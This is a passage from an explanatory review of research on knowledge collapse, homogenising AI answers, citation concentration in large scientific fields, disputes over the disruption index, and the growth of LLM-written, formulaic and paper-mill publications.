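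Other kinds of variety have fallen. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of models with journalists' writing from two periods. The newer models used a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than the older ones, while the journalists' range stayed the same. Model collapse is probably not the main reason. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, examined open models whose developers had released versions from successive stages of training. The models' answers moved furthest towards those of other models at the stage when developers trained them on example conversations to turn them into assistants. Developers could therefore narrow a model's answers even if people wrote all of its original training text.

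### When people stop looking further

Knowledge collapse does not require retraining. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a community whose members can learn by traditional methods, which cover the full range of knowledge, or from an AI system that is cheaper but favours the centre of that range. The simulation measures the distance between the public's beliefs and the truth, from 0 when the two match to 1 when they have nothing in common. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI has no price advantage and 0.22 if AI is 20% cheaper, a ratio of 2.3 before rounding.

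The loss builds up because each generation inherits its sense of what there is to know from the previous one. The Decoder, a news site, describes this as an "epistemic horizon" fixed by what the previous generation preserved. People who never encounter an unusual idea have no reason to pay extra to look for more. But Peterson's learners, unlike AI models, can choose their sources, and they will seek out unusual knowledge if they value it enough. The figure of 2.3 depends on one set of assumptions about prices and learning, so it is an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast.

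Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, raise a similar concern but describe a different mechanism. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as one patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. When AI gives them good advice about the case, they study less and add less to that shared knowledge. Nobody takes this loss into account, because each person's contribution is tiny and brings no reward.

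General knowledge also ages as the world changes. In simplified notation, the stock X changes from one period to the next by

new X = 1 / (S + 1/(X + L)),

where L is what people's efforts add and S is the rate of ageing. Take S = 0.1 and a stock of 4. People must add about 2.67 in every period to keep it there. If they add only 1, the stock drops to 3.33 in the next period and eventually settles at 2.7. In the full model it falls further, since general knowledge is what makes studying a case worthwhile, and people with less of it study less.

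Whether the stock of general knowledge falls to zero depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% cut in the reward for effort reduces effort by less than 4%, better AI lowers the stock but some general knowledge survives. If the response is stronger, a community whose stock drops too low cannot recover, and once AI advice passes a certain accuracy, every community ends up with no general knowledge. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in the long run, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off.

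*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts the basic mechanism but objects that the dramatic result depends on that response to incentives, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. It also disputes the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues do mention that AI has helped design proteins, and in an extension of the model they let AI produce data without human effort. Knowledge can still collapse in that version, but some general knowledge remains. The best evidence Acemoglu and colleagues have for the mechanism comes from outside science. Programmers asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a public help site, once they could ask a chatbot instead.

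People can also interrupt the process. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn for themselves, copy one another or copy an AI system that tracks the population's average. Copying took less effort but brought the population no lasting benefit, a result anthropologists call Rogers' paradox. The population did benefit when people whose copied answer failed then learned for themselves, much as scientists do when they test what they read.

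### How varied AI answers are

Peterson's result depends on AI answers being narrower than the alternatives. Wright and colleagues tested this assumption on 27 models. They asked each model about 155 topics in 200 ways, and split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. After grouping claims that meant the same thing, they calculated the effective number of distinct claims on each topic. Four claims count as four if they are equally common, but as about 2.6 if one makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each.

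Variety rose in three of the four model families tested, contrary to what many researchers expected. Yet no model's answers were as varied as the results of a plain web search. The top 40 pages from Google contained an effective 3,110 claims per topic, 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most varied model in the study. Models gave considerably more varied answers when they searched for sources first. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

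The comparison applies more to a population of users than to any individual, since few people ask the same question in 200 ways or read 40 web pages. Wright and colleagues also excluded obscure topics, because each of the 125 topics they chose by hand had to have a reasonably good Wikipedia article. Minority hypotheses often have no such article, and the gap may be wider for them.

The most similar later studies measure something different, and one of them seems at first to contradict the encouraging trend. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) asked open-ended questions of 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and used software to score how far apart in meaning the answers from different companies' models were. When the models were asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest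 models to below 0.40 among the latest. For a broader set of real users' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

Both trends can be real. Suppose one model offers hypotheses 1 to 10 on some question and a second offers 11 to 20. A few years later, each offers hypotheses 1 to 15. Each model has become more varied, the trend Wright and colleagues measured, and the two have become more alike, the trend Patel and colleagues measured. Someone who consults both now finds 15 hypotheses instead of 20.

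Parikh asked 105 models for single words and counted exact matches, because software that scores similarity can mistake different answers for similar ones. When the models were asked to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". A single answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of 96 categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data. Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the second most common one. But Parikh found no general trend across releases after allowing for the difference between companies' cheaper and more powerful models. Several families had become more conformist, while the newest Claude models had become less so. The evidence that models agree with one another more than people do is therefore stronger than the evidence that their agreement is growing. These single-word tasks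 are also very different from scientific work such as explaining a disease.

### How much of this applies to science

Science has two protections that these models mostly leave out. The first is its archive of past work. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' condition holds almost by design where journals and libraries keep published work, and developers can still train models on papers from 1940. The archive also weakens Acemoglu and colleagues' argument. If knowledge does not age, S in their equation is zero and the stock can never fall, however little anybody learns. The second protection is that scientists earn their reputations by publishing general knowledge, which gives them a reason to produce it that the people in Acemoglu and colleagues' model lack. They have much less reason to read widely or check other people's work, which are the efforts AI is most likely to replace.

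But an archived paper helps a hypothesis only if somebody finds it and follows it up, which hardly anyone did with the 1940 report of spiral bacteria. Language models that can search make old papers easier to find, but this helps less if many of the sources they find are machine-written. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates models that look up their own earlier answers, and warns that software for detecting AI text offers no protection when a person writes an article around a model's answer. The list of ideas in such an article still comes from the model, even though a person wrote the words. A review author who takes the candidate explanations from a chatbot could therefore omit the same hypotheses it did, and the next chatbot would find the incomplete list in a respectable journal.

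The second protection is laboratory experiments, which keep adding data that no model wrote. In both Shumailov and colleagues' and Hodel and West's studies, even 10% real text in each round slowed the decline. But laboratories produce data for the hypotheses they are testing, so popular hypotheses get new evidence every year while abandoned ones get none. An abandoned hypothesis survives only in its old papers and in what later authors say about them. That small part of the literature can realistically be described as copies of copies, and an experiment that feeds models' own citation choices back to them comes closer to testing this than any of the work on general text.

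## What citation records showed about volume before chatbots

The number of papers published each year was rising long before chatbots could write them, so we can use older citation records to directly test the effects of volume. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, which the Web of Science database sorts into 241 subjects. They compared years when a subject had few new papers with years when it had many.

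"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science", a 2021 paper by Johan Chu and James Evans, predicted that large fields would favour established papers, partly because reviewers and readers have too much to read. They judge a new paper by its relation to papers they already know, so an idea that fits nothing familiar is less likely to be published, read or cited. Researchers respond by tying their work to famous papers, which adds to those papers' citations.

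The other reason is that new ideas compete for readers. A new paper normally gains readers gradually, as they find it in other papers' references, but in a crowded field other new papers draw those readers away first. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, a single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, many small slides run into one another and none spreads far.

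### What changes as a field grows

In electrical and electronic engineering, the largest field in the data, citations shifted towards the top as annual output grew.

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

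The top 1% of a large field contains more papers than the top 1% of a small one. If the number of cited papers grew in step with annual output, the top 0.1% in the last row contains as many papers as the top 1% in the first, but its share is 5.7% rather than 8.6%. The share held by a fixed number of top papers would therefore have fallen, even though the share held by a fixed percentage rose.

The ranking of the most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked each subject's 50 most-cited papers every year and correlated each ranking with the next year's, where 1 means the order didn't change and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. The predicted correlation rises from 0.25 when a field publishes 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 when it publishes 100,000. In the largest fields, annual citations to the most-cited papers held steady on average, while citations to papers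 just outside the top 1% fell by about 17% a year.

Some of this stability would appear even if researchers in large and small fields read the same way, because leading papers in large fields have higher citation counts. Chance moves a citation count by roughly its square root. A leading paper that averages 9 citations a year will gain or lose about 3 by chance, which is enough to change the ranking. One that averages 900 will gain or lose about 30, or 3%.

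The results for new papers are harder to explain this way. A paper's chance of ever reaching the top 0.1% of its field fell when it came out alongside many others, even though a larger field has more places in its top 0.1%. The papers that succeeded also got there faster in larger fields. Chu and Evans estimate that successful papers from 1980 took a median of nine years to reach the top 0.1% if their field published 1,000 papers that year, but less than one year if it published 100,000. This pattern is bad for a minority hypothesis, which usually has to win readers gradually.

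### Size or age?

Fields also grow as they age, and an old field's canon may be stable because its researchers have found good foundations. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, concede that they cannot rule this out directly. When they compared each subject with itself over time and allowed for the calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, growth from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would add 0.18, a little over a third of the rise from 0.25 to 0.74. Size still has an effect, but a much smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

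They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%. This counts against the idea that only newcomers cite the canon more, and it fits the overload explanation.

However, the same papers can remain the most cited without holding back new ideas. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) suggests that the most-cited papers may describe useful methods, which gather citations as the number of scientists grows. The most-cited paper in all of science introduced a way to measure protein, which researchers on both sides of a dispute can use. The article rejects this explanation for physics, because the leading papers in *Applied Physics Letters* are not methods papers. But the explanation fits molecular biology, where another paper on measuring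 protein, from 1976, has been the most cited every year since 1982. Chu and Evans themselves say that nobody would call that field stagnant.

### The disruption index

Chu and Evans also measured whether new papers displace old ones, using the disruption index, which other researchers call the CD index. It sorts later papers into three groups: F papers cite the paper in question but none of its references, B papers cite both, and R papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The formula, as Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, give it, is

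D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

If 10 later papers cite only the new paper, 5 cite both and 35 cite only its references, D is (10 − 5)/50, or 0.1. The score runs from −1 to 1. The assumption is that a paper has replaced its predecessors if later authors cite it without citing them.

Chu and Evans counted a paper as disruptive if its disruption score was above zero. The predicted share of such papers falls from 49% in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year to 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000. The predicted share scoring in the top 5% of all papers falls from 8.8% to 3.6% and then 0.6%, or 88, 360 and 600 papers a year. The number of highly disruptive papers therefore rises about sevenfold while the field grows a hundredfold. Whether the field loses anything depends on its readers' ability to find those 600 papers among the 100,000.

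All of this depends on the index working, which researchers have disputed since 2023. That year, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become far less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. Holst and colleagues traced the decline to papers with no recorded references. Such a paper has no B or R papers, so a single later citation gives it a perfect score of 1. These entries are more common among older papers. When Holst and colleagues checked the originals of 100 of them at random, 93 had references that the database had missed. Without the perfect scores, the decline in disruptiveness among papers almost disappeared.

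Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline persists when they leave out papers without references and use the critics' data and statistical model. They also found that a fifth of the items they could check in the critics' sample were not research, including obituaries, editorials and 456 *For Dummies* guides. *Nature* published the critique and a reply on the same day in August 2026. The announcement from the critics' university in Brussels (VUB, 2026) still says that almost the entire decline disappears, but the critique's published title says only that data errors "can partially drive" it. *The Economist* called the question moot.

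Longer reference lists cause a separate problem that correct data would not solve. The average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024). As lists grow, more later papers cite any given older work, so R rises and the score shrinks towards zero. After controlling for this and other factors in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, Petersen and colleagues found that the trend was no larger than noise.

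R cannot turn a positive score negative, so Chu and Evans's measure is less affected. But longer reference lists can also move papers from F to B. Suppose each paper that cites an earlier paper has a 3% chance of also citing any given one of its references. If the earlier paper has 10 references, about 74% of citing papers will cite none of them (0.97¹⁰), and its score will probably be positive. If it has 40, only about 30% will cite none, and its score will probably be negative, although its ideas are just as new. Reference lists and fields grew over the same decades, so longer lists may explain part of the fall from 49% to 13%.

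Defenders of the index point to the number of studies that agree with them. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Some of those use the text of patents or the features of cars instead of citations. The exceptions include a rise among economics papers related to machine learning. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the list, and many of the studies use the same databases and index, so they are not 105 independent confirmations.

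Larrègue and Gingras (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. In data from another study that used the index, the countries with the largest share of disruptive papers were Iraq, at 57.5%, and Nigeria, at 56%. China had 26.9%. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect features of small or poorly funded research systems, or authors citing local work in place of internationally known papers. The index is based on citations, which people make for many reasons. Chu and Evans's evidence that large fields entrench their canon does not use the index, and it is the stronger part of their case.

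### What happens when a leading scientist dies

In Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), the economist Joshua Graff Zivin questioned how anyone can define novelty, or fields that blend into one another. He had earlier co-written a study that comes closer to an experiment, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), which examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The researchers used software that groups papers by topic to identify the small subfields in which these scientists worked, then compared those subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist had lived.

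After a scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by about 5%, which may be due to chance. Most of the new authors came from outside the subfield and tended not to build on the dead scientist's work. The number of these new authors' papers among the 1% most cited in medicine rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

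These outsiders could have contributed earlier but were kept away. The scientists who died probably hadn't blocked them directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel judging federal grants and three others had edited journals. Outsiders mostly entered fields where the dead scientist had been especially eminent, which suggests that they had not wanted to challenge that person. They entered less where the scientist's close collaborators controlled grants or journals.

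The study shows that a field can miss good work without anyone rejecting it, because the people who would have done it never start. But the study is not evidence about volume, because a person's standing kept them out, and the subfields typically contained fewer than a hundred papers. The newcomers also worked on mainstream topics, and their papers did not overturn earlier work, as measured by the disruption index.

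### How one claim outgrew its evidence

Citation totals don't show which side of an argument gains. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, avoided this problem by reading every statement in the medical literature about a single claim. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed it and classified each of their 675 citations as supportive, neutral or critical.

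Ten of the papers contained the main experimental evidence. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this evidence. The supportive laboratory had written two of the critical papers itself, and those were neglected too, so authors seem to have chosen papers for their results rather than the laboratory's reputation.

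Greenberg found no paper that rebutted the critical results. Authors simply left them out, which is crowding out in a nearly pure form. Several habits helped the claim to spread:

- Authors cited reviews as if they were evidence. Of all the chains of citations that supported the claim, 95% ran through four reviews by one research group, none of which contained new data.
- Some authors cited critical results as support. One study had found none of the relevant protein in three of five patients, and three later papers said that it confirmed the claim.
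- A guess became a fact. One paper suggested that the protein "may represent early changes", and another cited it for the flat statement that the protein appears first.

To test how much the omissions mattered, Greenberg simulated a version of the literature in which every supportive statement also cited the available critical evidence. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers ranked among the authorities.

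Other studies have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a set of studies on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, in which an article questioning the operation received only two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* found that papers reporting harm from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers reporting none.

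Greenberg's literature was tiny by the standards of electrical engineering, at 242 papers over about 15 years, and a specialist could have read all of it. A few reviews that omit the same results can therefore be enough to crowd them out, even when few papers are published. But citations don't reliably show what readers believed. A doctor may have doubted the claim and cited it anyway to explain why a grant application mattered, and readers who rejected it may have written nothing.

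### Extra papers without extra readers

People wrote all the papers in these records, and most people who write papers also read them. If a field doubles both its researchers and its papers, the average paper therefore has as many readers as before. But if the same researchers use LLMs to publish twice as many papers and have no more time to read, the average paper loses half its readers. Chu and Evans's data end in 2014, when fields grew mostly by adding scientists, so their results may understate the overload that machine-written papers would cause.

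The other mechanism they propose, competition among new ideas, may matter less, because it operates only if the additional papers contain new ideas. A thousand machine-written variations on a familiar result would take up reviewers' time and add citations to the canon, but they would not introduce new ideas that compete with a minority hypothesis.

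## How much of the literature is machine-written or mass-produced

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. The monthly total took those eight years to double, and then doubled again in two, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives these figures in arXiv's announcement of a limit on submissions. If the earlier pace had continued, September 2026 would have brought about 24,700.

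AI probably explains part of the difference, though some may come from fields attracting new people. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit. But Boboris also reports a sharp rise in submissions per author at arXiv and similar sites, so some of the extra papers come without extra readers.

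The totals combine several kinds of paper. For many, a researcher did the work and an LLM improved the English. Others run a formulaic analysis on a public dataset. Some come from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated or formulaic papers or authorship on them. Still others report research done largely by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. These kinds of paper differ in who chose the hypothesis, and so in what they could crowd out.

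### Estimating LLM use from vocabulary

LLMs use some words more often than most scientists do, including "delves", "potential" and even "these". Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, looked for 379 such words in 1.19 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. For each word, they measured the trend from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and extended it to predict how often authors would have used the word without LLMs.

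In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a predicted 33%. An LLM must therefore have touched at least 17% of abstracts, if the prediction is right. The true share is higher, because some edited abstracts would have contained the word anyway. If β is the share of texts that an LLM edited, then

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM,

where q is the observed frequency of the word, and the two p's are its frequencies in human and LLM-edited texts. Nobody knows p_LLM, but it can't exceed 1, so β is at least (q − p_human)/(1 − p_human). For "these", that gives 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

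Searching for a single word still misses most edited texts, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set. With one set, the share of papers containing none of the words fell from 17% in 2022 to 5% in 2025. If every LLM-edited paper contains at least one of the words, that fall implies that LLMs edited about 70% of papers. The published estimate for this set is 68%, after allowing for earlier trends. Sets of very rare words miss too many edited papers, while sets of very common words match nearly every paper, leaving too few unmatched papers to compare. Holzwarth and colleagues tried several sets and kept the one that gave the highest minimum share of edited papers, provided its statistical error was small. On simulated texts with a known answer, the method was accurate to within two percentage points.

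By this method, 19% of papers showed LLM use in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. In December 2025 alone, the share was 89%. To compare sections of different lengths, Holzwarth and colleagues took random 255-word passages. In that month, they found signs of an LLM in 68% of passages from discussion sections, 46% of those from results and 32% of those from methods.

These estimates are much higher than most earlier ones. Studies that used only the gap in word frequency put LLM use in 2024 at 12% to 16%, but that gap gives only a minimum, as the example of "these" shows. The new estimates are closer to what scientists report. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used LLMs to help with writing.

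The estimate's main weakness is that it depends on predicting how people would have written without LLMs, which becomes less reliable every year. Scientists who read a lot of LLM text may pick up its vocabulary, which would inflate the estimate, while those who know the telltale words may avoid them. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked 80 terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. Some became less common between 2024 and 2025 while others kept spreading, so a list of words compiled in 2024 can go out of date.

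Even a perfect estimate would not show whether a paper's ideas came from a person or a chatbot. If a researcher spends ten years on an unpopular hypothesis and then asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, the paper counts toward the 89% just as it would if a chatbot had invented the whole argument. Help with English seems to explain much of the total. In 2025 the estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest, with 28% in the United Kingdom and 85% in South Korea. That kind of help could even bring minority hypotheses to readers who would otherwise have missed them.

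The high figure for discussion sections is more concerning, because authors use these sections to interpret their results and consider rival explanations. An LLM biased towards common views could do more damage there than in a description of methods. Word counts can't show whether this happened, because they don't distinguish changes in wording from changes in the argument.

### One journal's submissions

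The management journal *Organization Science* examined its submissions before they had passed through editors and reviewers. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 with Pangram, a commercial AI detector that scores how much of a text an LLM appears to have written. The analysis mostly used abstracts, after a check on 230 full manuscripts showed that abstracts were a fair guide on average.

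Submissions in 2024 and 2025 were 42% higher than in the previous two years. The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell, so papers with more of it accounted for the entire increase. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI caused most of the growth, but the numbers alone don't prove this. The same pattern would appear if submissions had grown for another reason while authors who would have submitted anyway started using LLMs.

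Their comparison of business schools is better evidence. They identified 48 schools that had published more in prestigious journals after a ranking based on such publications appeared in 2005, and matched them with 48 that had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions with substantial AI writing rose more in the first group. LLMs seem to have increased output most where employers count papers.

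Editors accepted few of the papers that an LLM had mostly written. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The last figure may be slightly too low, because 46 of the 473 papers apparently had no decision yet. The table also doesn't show that using an LLM made papers worse, because the AI score no longer predicted the decision when Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same author. Authors who rely heavily on LLMs may have had weaker papers to begin with.

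A selective journal, then, rejects most papers that are heavily machine-written. They still take up editors' time, and 144 of the 473 went on to reviewers. The rejected papers may have been published in less selective journals, and the audit did not measure whether unconventional papers fared worse as submissions rose.

### Formulaic papers from public datasets

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews, examines and takes samples from about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. Anyone can download the results, and free software can extract and analyse them automatically. The latest release contains more than 700 variables, which make about 245,000 pairs. Even if no two variables were related, about 12,000 of those pairs would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance.

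For *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of literature and found 341 papers that used the survey to link a single factor to a single health condition. An average of 4 a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by 9 October. Health research using large databases also grew, but much more slowly. Suchak and colleagues connect the surge with AI-assisted production. LLMs may well have sped it up, but ChatGPT can't have started it, because it came out only in the last weeks of 2022, when the count had already jumped.

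Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers linking it to factors such as vitamin C, cadmium in the blood, waist size and poor dental health. A team that tests 28 factors together has to apply a stricter threshold to each, because some will look important by chance. Researchers can avoid this stricter threshold when each factor is tested in a separate paper. When Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction to all 28 links, only 13 remained significant. They acknowledge that the right number of tests to correct for is debatable.

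Many of these papers also repeat one another. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* found 411 papers that used this survey to study the same factor and condition as at least one other paper. There were 3 in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled between 2022 and 2024. Three pairings of factor and condition had six papers each. The six papers in each set can draw on the same people, so they resemble the invented case of one unlucky result reported five times.

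The 341 papers proposed 169 factors for 138 conditions, and most of the conditions had only one factor linked to them, so a few of the links may be minority hypotheses. The papers are biased towards whatever the survey measured. A proposed cause missing from both the questionnaire and the blood tests gets no papers, which is the pattern Messeri and Crockett predicted for hypotheses that don't suit the tools. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* argues that some groups have no hypothesis and just correlate variables until they find a significant result. The *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* describe similar problems with other large health databases, including UK Biobank.

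### Paper mills

Paper mills were mass-producing papers well before chatbots, often from templates in which only the technical terms change. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, combined experts' lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected mill papers. The number of these papers published each year had been doubling every 1.5 years, while the output of the literature as a whole doubled every 15. At those rates, the former would grow tenfold in five years and the latter by 26%.

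The collection contains only papers that somebody noticed, so better detection could account for some of the growth. The New York Times (2025) reported that Richardson's team estimates the true number may be 100 times larger.

The mills need cooperative journals. At *PLOS ONE*, a large general journal, Richardson and colleagues flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 30.2% of the papers the journal later retracted. They also studied a company that advertised guaranteed publication in a changing list of journals. One of these, a journal on HIV care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts. Such an article may help its author get promoted, but it is unlikely to distract HIV researchers from a neglected hypothesis.

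Mill papers within a field's own topics are a greater threat, and they are unevenly spread. Richardson and colleagues compared neighbouring areas of research on RNA, the molecule that carries and regulates genetic instructions. Journals retracted about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but up to about 4% of those on long non-coding RNAs, which regulate genes without coding for proteins. Journals corrected ordinary errors at similar rates in all these areas, so the difference in retractions is less likely to be due only to readers checking some areas more carefully. *The landscape of biomedical research*, a map of papers arranged by the similarity of their abstracts, also shows retractions clustered around cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNA, another regulatory RNA.

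In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to tell retracted paper mill articles from presumably genuine ones by their titles and abstracts. The model flagged 261,245 of 2.65 million cancer research papers from 1999 to 2024, or 9.9%. The flagged share rose from about 1% a year in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of average citations, it passed 10% in 2022.

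A flag means that a paper resembles paper-mill products, which is weaker than evidence of fraud. In tests, the model caught 87% of mill papers and wrongly flagged 1% to 4% of genuine ones. If 100 of every 1,000 cancer papers come from mills, then at the higher error rate the model flags 87 of those and 39 of the 900 genuine papers, so about 30% of its flags are wrong. At the lower rate, about 8% are wrong. The genuine papers in the tests came largely from leading journals and Nordic institutions, so the error rate for ordinary papers could differ.

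The flagged papers made up 22% of papers on stomach cancer, 21% on bone cancer and 20% on liver cancer, but less than 2% in areas such as epidemiology and supportive care. Scancar and colleagues suggest that paper mills choose popular topics and reuse old templates, and that data in molecular cancer research are easy to fake. A researcher with an unusual idea about stomach cancer therefore faces far more competition from suspect papers than one with an unusual idea about supportive care.

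### Whether anyone reads them

Papers that nobody reads do little to crowd out a hypothesis that is already in print. Citations, the usual evidence of readership, are a poor guide here. Scancar and colleagues note that paper mills often cite their own papers, possibly as a service to clients who pay for citations. Bought citations can still bring a fabricated paper real readers, because some search engines rank heavily cited papers higher.

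The journals that published the Suchak and colleagues sample are not obscure either. Their average impact factor was 3.6, which means their recent papers typically received a few citations a year, although the formulaic ones may have received fewer. Journals had retracted only 34% of the 2,213 papers that Richardson and colleagues linked through duplicated images, so retraction doesn't reliably remove suspect work. Even unread manuscripts take work to process. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) mentions reports that submissions based on the NHANES survey had overwhelmed some journals.

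LLMs also add references to papers that don't exist. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used software to check 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security, followed by a manual check of 2,530 suspicious cases. This confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 papers. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. These errors suggest that some authors don't check their sources carefully, but 739 references in 2.2 million are far too few to shift attention between hypotheses.

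### Research by AI agents

Text analysis is least useful for research that AI agents carried out. Gartenberg and colleagues point out that Pangram cannot detect AI use in background research or programming. It would classify a paper as human if an agent chose the hypothesis and ran the analysis but a scientist wrote the text, and as AI-generated if the scientist did everything except the writing.

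Avasthi argues that work done with agents is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. When they do, agents could let a researcher test an unpopular hypothesis in days instead of months. But if researchers accept the questions an agent suggests, many of them may end up testing the same few ideas. Finished papers seldom show whether the question came from the researcher or the agent, so measuring how often each happens would require earlier drafts and the researchers' exchanges with the agent.

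## Observational studies of AI use and the breadth of science

Analyses of millions of papers can show whether scientists who use AI cover less ground than those who don't. Two large studies seem to disagree, but they can both be right because they define AI use differently and measure different kinds of breadth. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), found that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), found that scientists who write with LLMs cite a wider range of earlier work.

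### The topics that AI-using papers cover

Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used an AI method. The model classified 310,957 papers (0.75%) as using one. Most of the period predates chatbots, and the most common methods were older forms of machine learning, such as neural networks that classify images. A paper would not count as using AI if its authors had used ChatGPT only to write it.

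To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a second model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI-using papers at random from a discipline, found their average position and measured the "knowledge extent", which is the distance from that position to the farthest paper. They repeated the draw 1,000 times, and did the same for papers that did not use AI. The samples have to be equal in size because a larger one is more likely to contain a distant outlier. The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI-using papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields.

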